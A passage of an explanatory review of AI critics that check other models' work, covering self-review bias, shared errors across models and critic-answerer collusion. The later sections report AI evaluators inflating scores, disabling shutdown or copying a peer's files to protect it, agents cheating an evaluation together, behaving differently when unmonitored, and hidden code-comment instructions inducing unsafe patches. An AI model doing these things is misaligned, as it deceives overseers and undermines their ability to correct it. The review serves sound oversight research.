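The 64.5% figure is also weak evidence of how often models overlook their natural errors, because Tsui inserted the errors. In a separate test, Tsui took mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as part of a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so changing who appears to have written the answer helps only a little with small models' natural errors. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest.

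Tsui acknowledges a limitation of the comparison. The model starts a new turn when the error is in the user's message, but continues an existing reply when the error is its own. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of starting a new turn, though a developer who moves an answer into a new conversation changes both.

### Rating a patch as one's own work

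Developers often ask a coding agent to review a change it has just made. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether this makes the agent too lenient. They asked models to write a *patch* (a change to the code) for real problems from open-source software projects, and then to rate how likely each patch was to be correct. They then used the projects' own tests to see which patches worked.

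Each model rated its patches in three formats. In the first, the patch appeared in a user's message in a fresh conversation. In the second, the model wrote and rated the patch in the same response. In the third, the patch appeared as the model's previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating.

Khullar and colleagues used a score called *AUROC* ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve") to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with a tie counting as half. Random ratings score 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

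When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh conversation, the AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a correct patch above a faulty one, was 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when GPT-5 rated a patch in the same response that produced it, and to 0.92 when it did so in the next turn. It fell mostly because GPT-5 gave higher ratings to faulty patches, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch.

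An AUROC of 0.99 is much higher than expected, given how critics perform on bugs in large projects. The working and faulty patches in this test may have been unusually easy to tell apart, so the drop could be larger or smaller on other tests.

Khullar and colleagues found the same tendency with security risks. They hid instructions in code comments to make models write unsafe patches, and kept only the patches where this worked. In one setting, models were five times more likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as their own work.

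In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document by email at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action. Large shifts towards greater caution were five to ten times rarer. The bias appeared in all ten models, though not in every test.

Telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect on its ratings. Khullar and colleagues showed models a patch in a fresh conversation and said that the model had written it, said that another model had, or said nothing about its author. A model's average ratings under these conditions usually differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. The bias appeared when the patch was in the model's own part of the conversation. Telling an agent to treat its previous turn as a stranger's work may therefore be a poor substitute for starting a new conversation.

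Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias either. Tsui found that reasoning models have little or no blind spot, but those models had to recover from mistakes that someone else had inserted, while Khullar and colleagues' models judged patches they had written themselves. A model that reasoned its way to a faulty patch may repeat the same reasoning when it reviews the patch.

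The bias was also much weaker, and often absent, when a model rated another model's work in the same formats. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's patches even when they appeared in its own part of the conversation. A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on stored patches from other models could therefore expect it to separate good patches from bad almost perfectly, but get only 0.89 or 0.92 when the agent reviews its own. An approval cut-off based on the stored patches would also let through too many of the agent's own faulty patches.

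### How to show a critic the work

The simplest precaution is to open a new conversation and put the answer in the user's message. This takes more computation than a follow-up question because the model has to process the material again. The new conversation should leave out the discussion that produced the answer but include the original task and any sources the critic needs. For example, the critic can't identify the file-access function as unsafe unless the conversation includes the rule that files outside `/safedir` are off limits.

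A critic must see the rationale to find flaws in it, but a developer could have the critic judge the answer first and read the rationale afterwards. Tufano and colleagues similarly advise human reviewers to look at code before they read an AI's comments.

Fresh conversations do not always produce better critiques. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, put 150 errors into 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, and had the same model review them in different ways:

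| Type of review | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation, document only | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Same conversation, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Same conversation, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |

A review in a fresh conversation was clearly better than a second review in the old one. Compared with a single review in the old conversation, it found no more of the errors, and its small overall advantage could have been due to chance. Song had inserted the errors, so Claude was not reviewing its own mistakes, and Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that the bias is weaker in such cases. The experiment was also small, and Song excluded one set of results because its records were unreliable.

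Repeating the review is not a good alternative. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites a follow-up experiment by Song in which a second round of review produced 62% more false alarms and worse results overall.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes Rethlas, a mathematics system that, like ProofCouncil, withholds the answerer's history from its critic. The agent that writes proofs can draw on its earlier attempts and dead ends. The agent that checks the proofs starts afresh with each draft and is given only the proof and its references.

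Another proof system, *QED* (2026), separates the two agents because sharing a conversation had led to circular reasoning. In its developers' tests on research problems, the checker accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs produced with GPT-5.5, and none of the 17 turned out to be wrong. That is encouraging, but with so few accepted proofs, the true share of accepted proofs that are wrong could still be as high as about 16%.

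## Do different models miss the same errors?

A fresh conversation hides from the critic the discussion that led to a mistake, but the critic is still the model that made it. A developer can instead use a different model, hoping it will catch different errors. This helps less the more often both models miss the same error.

As an illustration, suppose that one checker misses 50% of errors and another misses 30%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of the errors. If the first checker also misses everything that the second one misses, both miss 30%, and the first adds nothing. In general, when the checkers miss shares p and q of the errors, the share that both miss is

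pq + r × √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)),

where r is the correlation between their misses. It is zero for independent misses and positive when the checkers tend to miss the same errors. With r = 0.4, both miss about 24%. Adding the first checker to the second then cuts the undetected errors from 30% to 24%, which is about two-fifths of the improvement that independence would give.

A correlation of 0.4 is realistic for language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the "errors"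 may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

The largest studies of shared errors use multiple-choice tests. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected models' answers from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

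Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But some pairs of models agreed much more than others did. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same underlying architecture about 8 points more often. This is unsurprising, since a company often builds several models from the same base or data.

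Accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than an average pair, whereas sharing a company added only two points. One possible explanation is that accurate models no longer make careless mistakes, which tend to differ from model to model, and their remaining errors come from misconceptions common in their training data. Kim and colleagues did not test this.

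Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure compares their observed agreement, c_obs, with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, c_exp:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

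For example, two independent models that each get 80% of four-option questions right will both be right on 64% of them and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so c_exp is 0.653. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, κ is 0.147/0.347, or about 0.42. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

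Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the trend.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge written answers by 39 models, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model had nevertheless done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the pattern remained after they controlled for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. A developer who switches critics to avoid a model's leniency towards its own output may therefore still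 get some of that leniency if the new critic makes similar mistakes.

It would be useful to predict which models fail together before choosing a critic. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to do this from the way models write. They collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could compress two models' replies together. If C(x) and C(y) are the compressed lengths of two replies and C(xy) is the length when they are joined, the distance between them is

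(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

Suppose two replies compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately. If they compress to 130 bytes together, they share many patterns, and the distance between them is (130 − 100)/120 = 0.25. The distance rises to about 0.92 if they compress to 210 bytes together, because they share few patterns. Tieman and Markou then repeated the calculation on scrambled text to remove the part of the distance that came only from which characters the models used.

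Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks tested, after controlling for accuracy and for differences in the meaning of their replies. The average rank correlation was −0.22, so differences in writing account for only about 5% of the variation. Differences in meaning alone did not predict how many wrong answers a pair shared. Even the pairs that wrote most differently shared more wrong answers than expected by chance. Nobody has yet tested whether critics chosen for writing differently catch more errors.

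### From wrong answers to missed flaws

These results are indirect evidence about critics. Kim and colleagues' 60% figure covers only the questions that both models got wrong, and it doesn't measure how common those questions are. Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time might both be wrong on 1% of questions or on 8%, and in either case they could choose the same wrong option on 60% of those shared errors.

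A critic also does a different job from a model taking a test, because it reads a finished answer. It may spot a false step that it would have taken itself, or miss a gap in someone else's proof even though it would have picked the right option on a test. Shared wrong answers matter most when a critic checks an answer by solving the problem itself, because a critic that reaches the same wrong result will approve it. Zhou and colleagues found that critics often checked answers this way.

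Judging between two finished responses is closer to a critic's job. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which response was better in each of the same 400 pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, two judges with this average accuracy and correlation would both be wrong on nearly 5% of the pairs, so the second would repeat about 60% of the first one's mistakes. Using models from different companies did not help much. The correlation between leading models from different companies was 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

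Errors overlap less on some tasks. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on checking AI agents' work against lists of requirements. On average, their errors overlapped by 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. The comparable figure for Hossain and colleagues' three judges is about 42%, if overlap means the errors both models made as a share of the errors either made. The models in the 2026 paper often erred by reading requirements too strictly or too loosely, and GPT-5.4 in particular treated optional conditions as compulsory. Models may differ more in strictness than in their factual misconceptions.

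Low overlap doesn't show that models miss errors independently, though. In *AACR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for code review, three models found the same valid issue only 11 times, and many issues were found by only one model. Reviewers who each find few of the problems will seldom find the same ones, even if they tend to look in the same places.

The experiment closest to the opening calculation is *When Does a Second Model Help?*, which reused the 150 errors that Song had inserted into Claude Opus 4.6's work. Claude reviewed each item in a fresh conversation, and so did GPT-5.4. In the first run, they found these errors:

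| | GPT-5.4 found it | GPT-5.4 missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude found it** | 35 | 21 |
| **Claude missed it** | 29 | 65 |

If their misses had been independent, they would have missed about 54 of the same errors instead of 65. The correlation between their misses is about 0.31, a little lower than Kohli's average.

Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors, while two separate reviews by Claude found 64. Much of this gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer in this run. Of the 145 errors for which the mixed pair could be compared with two reviews by GPT-5.4, the mixed pair found 82 and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

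These counts are also uncertain. Software matched each report to the inserted errors partly by looking for Korean keywords, but Claude wrote most of its reviews in that run in English, so the software may have undercounted the errors it found. However, this was the best of Claude's three runs, so the counts may overstate how many errors it usually finds.

A different model also has its own knowledge gaps. Of the 1,995 false alarms from the GPT and Gemini reviewers, an automatic classification attributed 187 to such gaps. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a tool or feature Claude mentioned did not exist.

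### Errors that every critic misses

A *shared blind spot* is an error that critic and answerer both miss for the same reason, without any intent to hide it. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives an example from a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Four models from different families had to work out how many times something turned, including while it was speeding up. All four treated the acceleration the same way and answered 2,500 revolutions, but the correct answer was 3,536. Arithmetic slips would probably have produced four different numbers. The four models agreed on a wrong answer for only six of the science questions, at least two of which were not real shared errors, and for none of 530 mathematics problems.

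Some flaws are hard for any critic to find because they involve a whole argument. Kong and colleagues found that nearly 90% of the invalid proofs two critics had accepted contained faulty reasoning or structural problems, such as an incomplete argument. These may also be the most common kinds of error in the proofs, so the figure doesn't show that critics are especially bad at finding them.

Shared errors can also come from the task itself. Software engineers learned this from *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program and the system uses the majority output. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers each write a missile-interception program without communicating. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent mistakes would explain.

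In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They ran 48 programs on a million test cases. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance. They traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Taking the majority output of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

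Using different models reduces shared failures but doesn't eliminate them. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) combined programs written by twelve models. Majority votes among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When a single model had written all three, the figure was less than 30%.

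Critics can also miss errors because the task description is ambiguous. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 110 programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5, all of which passed the tests that the model could see but failed hidden ones. Reviewers from three model families read the programs 20 times in total and never flagged 57 of them. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of those 57, the task description didn't settle what the hidden tests required. If the raters are right, adding another model would help little, because the reviewer lacks a fact that only the user can supply. A critic could still point out the ambiguity so that the user knows what to clarify.

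The raters' judgement is weak evidence because Dong made this classification after seeing the results, and one of the raters was the AI agent that ran the study. Reviewers did flag many other programs whose descriptions were just as incomplete.

### Claude and GPT-5.5 review each other's programs

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each write solutions to 116 programming problems of medium or high difficulty. Each model then reviewed its own solutions and the other's without running any code, and the final programs were checked against hidden tests.

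| Writer | Reviewer | Programs that passed | Faulty programs fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | none | 71.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | none | 91.4% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 |

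Claude's review greatly improved GPT-5.5's programs, while GPT-5.5's review made Claude's worse. The two models are equally different from each other in both arrangements, so difference alone can't explain the opposite results. A simpler explanation is that Claude was much better at these problems. The programs Claude wrote by itself had a slightly higher pass rate than GPT-5.5's programs did after Claude's review, and they cost about half as much.

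Most of the improvement in GPT-5.5's programs didn't require a second model. Reviewing its own programs produced a net gain of 15 working ones, compared with 21 when Claude reviewed them. GPT-5.5 had spent an average of 39 seconds on each first draft and Claude 86 seconds, so the review may have given GPT-5.5 time for checks that Claude had already made while drafting. On the ten problems that Claude got wrong, GPT-5.5 and Claude each fixed three, so there is no sign that a different model was better at noticing Claude's mistakes, though ten problems are too few to rule it out.

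Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the direction of review from the effect of the difference in ability. The difference between the two mixed arrangements, 89.7% against 82.8%, was not statistically significant.

The experiment didn't measure only the quality of critiques, because the reviewer had to return a complete program every time. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced Claude's working method for finding a median with one that failed. If GPT-5.5 had written an objection instead, a judge could have asked for an input that broke Claude's program, and kept the program when GPT-5.5 couldn't provide one. Some repairs also had little to do with reviewing. One of Claude's 26 fixes only removed formatting marks that had stopped the testing software from reading the program.

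Anthropic and OpenAI have since released successors to both models, including the Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 that Hossain and colleagues tested, so the experiment is a poor guide to which company's current model should review the other's code.

### Choosing a critic for difference or ability

Other evidence suggests that differences between models do matter. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models judge solutions to problems with known answers, then measured how much more often the approved solutions were right than all solutions were. For example, if 60% of all solutions are right and 75% of the approved ones are, the gain is 15 points. Gains were largest when the critic came from a different model family than the solver and smallest when a model checked its own solutions.

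Models that were better at solving problems also approved more of the incorrect solutions written by themselves or their own model family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. A critic's ability can therefore be less useful when it is checking a closely related model's answer. The models tested were openly available and had at most 72 billion parameters. Errors by leading models from different companies may now be more alike.

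The most different critic available may simply be a bad one. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small, openly available ones, but the small models were right just 66% of the time. Suppose a leading model is wrong on 8 out of 100 comparisons and a second model reviews its choices. Hossain and colleagues' averages imply roughly the following:

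| Second model | Disagreements to check | Disagreements in which the second model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading model (r = 0.56) | 6 or 7 | 3 |
| A small model (r = 0.07) | 35 | 4 |

If a judge can quickly settle every disagreement, for instance by running a test, the small model is slightly more useful because it exposes one more mistake. If each check takes an hour, the judge would spend about 28 more hours finding that extra mistake. A judge who can't check at all should usually ignore the small model, since it is wrong in seven out of eight disagreements.

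Having the models vote doesn't avoid the problem. In Hossain and colleagues' test, a majority vote of GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time. A larger panel that added the three Gemini models and five small models had more varied errors but was right 91.5% of the time.

Even the ranking of two critics can depend on how a developer counts their objections. Dong compared GPT-5.6 Terra with a more capable Anthropic model as reviewers of Claude Haiku's programs, combining eight readings by each:

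| Objections counted | Reviewer | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those serious enough to block the program | GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Only those serious enough to block the program | Anthropic model | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| All | GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| All | Anthropic model | 59.1% | 34.0% |

A critic from another company looks far better at catching Claude's mistakes if only blocking objections are counted, but the Anthropic model looks better if all objections are counted. The Anthropic model reported a problem in many of the faulty programs but rarely rated it serious enough to block them. Dong also ran the Anthropic model on a setting that makes repeated readings nearly identical, which limited what eight readings could add. To find out which critic catches more errors, a developer would have to adjust both until they flagged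 the same share of correct programs, then compare how many of the answerer's natural errors each one found.

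## Could a critic and an answerer collude?

*Collusion* means that the critic notices a flaw and withholds it because doing so serves the critic or the answerer. In a shared blind spot, neither model notices the flaw. The judge receives a review with no objection in both cases.

Suppose a critic approves ChatGPT's file-access function without mentioning that a file in `/safedir_old` passes the check. If the critic approves the same code no matter who wrote it or what happens to the author, it probably doesn't know about the flaw. If it reports the flaw when reviewing a stranger's code, but not when an objection would get the answerer shut down, it can find the flaw and is withholding it.

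A critic needs a motive to collude. It might get more reward when answers pass, or training might have given it a goal that objecting would hinder. To favour one particular model, it must also recognise that model's work from its style, a label or a signal that both models understand, but it doesn't need to do this if it gets more reward for approving any answer. In either case, there must be little risk that someone will later find a flaw the critic let through and trace it back to the review.

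### How rewards alone can produce silence

A reward can keep a critic quiet even if it has no contact with the answerer. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a critic suspects a flaw and is right with probability p. It gains g if it reports the flaw and the judge confirms it, and loses c if the report is a false alarm. If it stays silent, the answer passes unchallenged and the critic gets s. Reporting is worth pg − (1 − p)c on average, so it pays better than silence only when

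p > (c + s) / (g + c).

With g = 1 and c = 3, the threshold is 75% if s = 0 and 87.5% if s = 0.5. A critic that is 80% sure of a flaw earns 0.2 on average by reporting it, so it does better to report the flaw if s = 0 and to stay silent if s = 0.5.

If s = 0, a critic that doesn't report a flaw it considers 60% likely is showing ordinary caution. OpenAI made a similar choice when it had its code reviewer leave out doubtful comments. But if the critic doesn't report a flaw it considers 80% likely because it is rewarded for approving the answer, this fits the definition of collusion, even though the two models have made no agreement.

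The calculation assumes that the critic accurately estimates how reliable its suspicions are, that the judge never makes mistakes, that any objection forfeits s, and that nobody discovers a missed flaw later. Models may not calculate expected rewards before writing a review, but training can still make the more highly rewarded behaviour more common.

A reward for approval can arise by accident when one network both writes answers and checks them. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a model that learns from its own verdicts on whether its answers meet a list of requirements. It can raise its reward by writing better answers or by checking them more leniently. Under a naive version of this training, the model's score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, fell by about 19 points in 400 steps. The paper calls the underlying failure "always-yes collapse", in which the checker approves almost everything.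 The collapse alone doesn't show whether the checker still detects flaws in the answers it approves.

Joint training can fail in other ways. *V1* (2026) warns that the answerer may start giving empty answers because they are easy to judge. In one experiment in *CoVerRL* (2026), the checker came to reject nearly every answer, right or wrong.

Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, observed two agents gradually start approving each other's work. Both agents ran on Qwen3.6-27B. In each of ten rounds, they completed separate tasks and then reviewed each other's answers. The rules allowed an agent to accept an answer only after receiving the complete log of the other's work. A typical log had 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but the agents could send only about 1,000, so they should have rejected every answer.

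After each round, the agents learned whether their verdicts had matched the truth, and they earned 10 points for each match. They solved about 87% of their tasks, so accepting an answer unseen earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting it earned 1.3. No agent accepted without the log in the first round, but every agent had done so by the sixth. Both agents accepted in 65.0% of rounds. When an agent learned that a rejection had been wrong, it usually wrote itself a private note that loosened the rule.

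In what Luo and colleagues call collusion, each agent had stopped insisting on evidence because the other was usually right. The agents were not hiding flaws they had found. This can still be harmful, since 10.5% of the agents' verdicts approved a wrong answer.

Penalizing wrong approvals is a fragile remedy, because a reviewer rewarded this way has more reason to approve without looking as answerers improve. Suppose the reviewer gains 1 point for a correct verdict and loses 1 for rejecting a good answer. If the answerer is right 87% of the time, the penalty for a wrong approval must exceed 12 points before rejecting answers unread scores higher than approving them unread. At 95%, it must exceed 37.

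### Would copies of a model cover for each other?

Some researchers worry about a more deliberate kind of collusion. Khullar and colleagues cite work by Evan Hubinger, Joe Carlsmith, Ryan Greenblatt and others on the possibility that a powerful model would not report a harmful action if it inferred that another copy of itself had taken it. Copies have the same weights, so they share any unintended aims that training produced. If an objection might lead the developer to retrain the model, raising it could leave both copies worse off. They might not need to communicate, because each could expect the other to reason as it does.

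This argument assumes that the model has aims beyond its current task and counts another copy's success as its own. Identical weights do not guarantee either. Two copies of a chess program, for example, will each try to beat the other.

The copies would also have to know that they are dealing with each other. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, tested whether five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, could recognise their own code. They showed each model one short program at a time and asked whether the model had written it. They averaged how often a model claimed its own programs and how often it disowned those of others. Guessing would score 50%, and the models scored between 49% and 58%.

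When the models had to pick their own program from a pair, some seemed to do much better. GPT-5 chose correctly 82% of the time against Grok 4 Fast. But GPT-5 usually wrote the longer program, and always picking the longer one would have been right 97.5% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 wrote short programs and picked its own only about 30% of the time. After Barkhordar and Thapa removed comments and standardised the layout and variable names, ten of the twelve results they retested were no better than chance.

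The models therefore seem to have judged by style and length, without recognising their own code. A simple classifier trained on the programs could still tell most pairs of authors apart after the clean-up, so the code contains clues to its author that a model might learn to use if training rewarded it for doing so. Longer programs may contain more clues than these exercises did.

A critic needs no such skill if it is told who wrote the answer. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose ideas for a story from a fixed list and then rate the selections on a seven-point scale. All ten rated selections labelled as their own higher than those labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. The average difference was about 0.4 points. Without labels, the eight models whose ratings varied enough to be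 informative showed no overall preference for their own selections, after adjusting for quality and each judge's strictness.

Labels seem to matter less when there is something definite to check, and they barely changed models' ratings of patches. Khullar and colleagues also saw little sign that, in fresh conversations, models were more lenient towards their own patches than towards those of other models. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) likewise found that AI judges were not noticeably more likely to credit a reviewer with finding a planted error when the reviewer came from their own model family.

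Newer models may also be less biased. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of tests by Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured transcripts it was told Claude had written, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview favoured them by less than 0.2 points out of 10.

This kind of favouritism is not collusion, because a biased model may simply think the work is better than it is. Self-attribution bias can also lead a model to approve faulty patches without intending to hide the faults.

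### Reviewers instructed to collude

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated code reviews in which several copies of a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, discussed a proposed change and voted on it. Each change had a hidden flaw, such as a missing access check. Some reviewers received secret instructions to get the change approved. In 316 of 504 attempts (63%), all the instructed reviewers voted to approve.

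Mohsin and Rahman count these attempts as successful, but the figure measures whether the instructed reviewers complied, not whether they won the vote. It shows that a model can approve flawed code on request, but gives little evidence of whether it would do so unprompted.

In a related experiment, committees voted on questions such as whether to fix security holes in voting software. Mohsin and Rahman invited some members to collude but told them the decision was theirs. Of these, 1,802 joined and 560 refused, but a member counted as joining if it either agreed in private or voted for the chosen option. Only 674 did both. The invitation also included the plan and a motive, so even these 674 had not come up with the idea themselves.

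### Collusion that nobody asked for

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, tested whether agents would collude without being told to. They gave pairs of agents a private channel while a larger group worked on a shared task, and report "unprompted collusion" in most of the 19 models they tested. In the mild example they print, one agent tells another that it will copy a poster, suggests a different job for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicating work. When the researchers told agents to collude, the agents often planned it in their messages but then cooperated with the larger group.

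*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) provides the closest evidence of a critic withholding a flaw. In one scenario, a model scored 20 pieces of another model's work, knowing that a low score would lead to the other model's shutdown. The work was bad enough to fail, but some evaluators inflated the score even though nobody had told them to protect the other model. In other scenarios, models could protect a peer by disabling a shutdown process or copying the peer's files to another server. All eight models tested protected a peer in at least some scenarios, and the rate of doing so reached 99% in some conditions.

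*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found the same general pattern, though the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across the four models compared, evaluators protected the employee about as much as they had protected the AI. This looks more like reluctance to write a damaging review than loyalty among AIs.

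An evaluator that sees failing work and reports a pass fits the definition of collusion, even if the other model has no part in it. But in these experiments, the evaluator was told what a bad score would lead to and how well the two models had worked together. A critic that knows only the task and the answer has much less reason to be lenient, so developers can remove some of the motive by giving it nothing else.

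Models have also cooperated to get around a check when nobody had planned an experiment to test for it. Greenblatt (2026), an investigator on METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026 to help each other cheat on an evaluation. The agents were answerers trying to fool an automatic scorer, and no critic was withholding criticism to help them.

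There is some evidence from staged evaluations that models sometimes collude without being told to, but no one seems to have documented a critic that found a flaw during an ordinary review and hid it to help the answerer. Such a case would be hard to document because an investigator would have to show that the critic had noticed the flaw.

### Remedies and their weaknesses

Debate addresses the motive to collude by rewarding the critic when the answerer loses. In the calculation above, this makes s negative. At s = −0.5, the threshold falls from 75% to 62.5%, so a critic with a 70% suspicion would report it. The judge would then face more false alarms. Opposed rewards also cover only what the developer scores, so if both models wanted to avoid retraining, they would still share that interest.

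Using a critic from a different developer avoids pairing the answerer with a copy of itself and makes a shared private signal less likely. But if leniency comes from reluctance to harm anyone, as the replication suggests, changing developers may not help. It also doesn't remove any reward for approval. Models from different companies make many of the same errors, so the new critic could still miss a flaw because it shares the answerer's blind spot.

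Luo and colleagues changed the reviewer's training reward so that a correct verdict earned 1 point only if the full log had arrived. Rejecting without the log earned nothing, and accepting without it lost 1 point. The share of rounds in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, while the agents solved about as many of their own tasks as before. When paired with an untrained partner, a trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position.

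The method depends on a program that checks whether the evidence arrived, and this check is hard to get right. When the agents could send whole logs, the program counted many approvals as unsupported because the log was nearly complete or had arrived in a different format. The reward also targets only approval without evidence, so a critic could still see the whole answer and keep quiet about a flaw.

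Developers could also look for signs of collusion in a model's activations. Mohsin and Rahman trained *probes*, small classifiers that read these activations, to pick out colluding agents. Their best probe perfectly separated colluders from agents that had received the same instruction and refused (AUROC 1.00). When they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing, the AUROC fell to 0.61, so the probe had mostly been detecting the instruction. A probe trained on agents' own choices did better without the instruction, with an AUROC of 0.73, but it caught only 45% of collusion attempts at a false alarm rate of 1% on honest discussions.

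Planted flaws make silence riskier. A developer puts known errors into some answers and penalizes the critic for failing to report them. If a share d of the flaws that the critic meets are planted, and missing one costs m, the threshold becomes

(c + s) / (g + c + dm).

With s = 0.5 and one flaw in ten planted, a penalty of about 6.7 lowers the threshold from 87.5% back to 75%. This works only if the critic cannot tell which flaws are planted. If it can, it can report every planted flaw and none of the others, making d effectively zero for the natural errors. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter in which the peer-preservation researchers summarise their results, describes models that complied when monitored and subverted a peer's shutdown when unmonitored. The researchers say they are not claiming the models have genuine intent.

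If a critic doesn't report a flaw that a developer planted in an answer, that doesn't prove collusion, because the critic may have failed to detect it. To distinguish the two, the developer can show the critic the same flawed answer many times and vary only the penalty the answerer would receive if the critic objected. If the critic reports the flaw less often when the penalty is high, an inability to detect it can't explain the difference.
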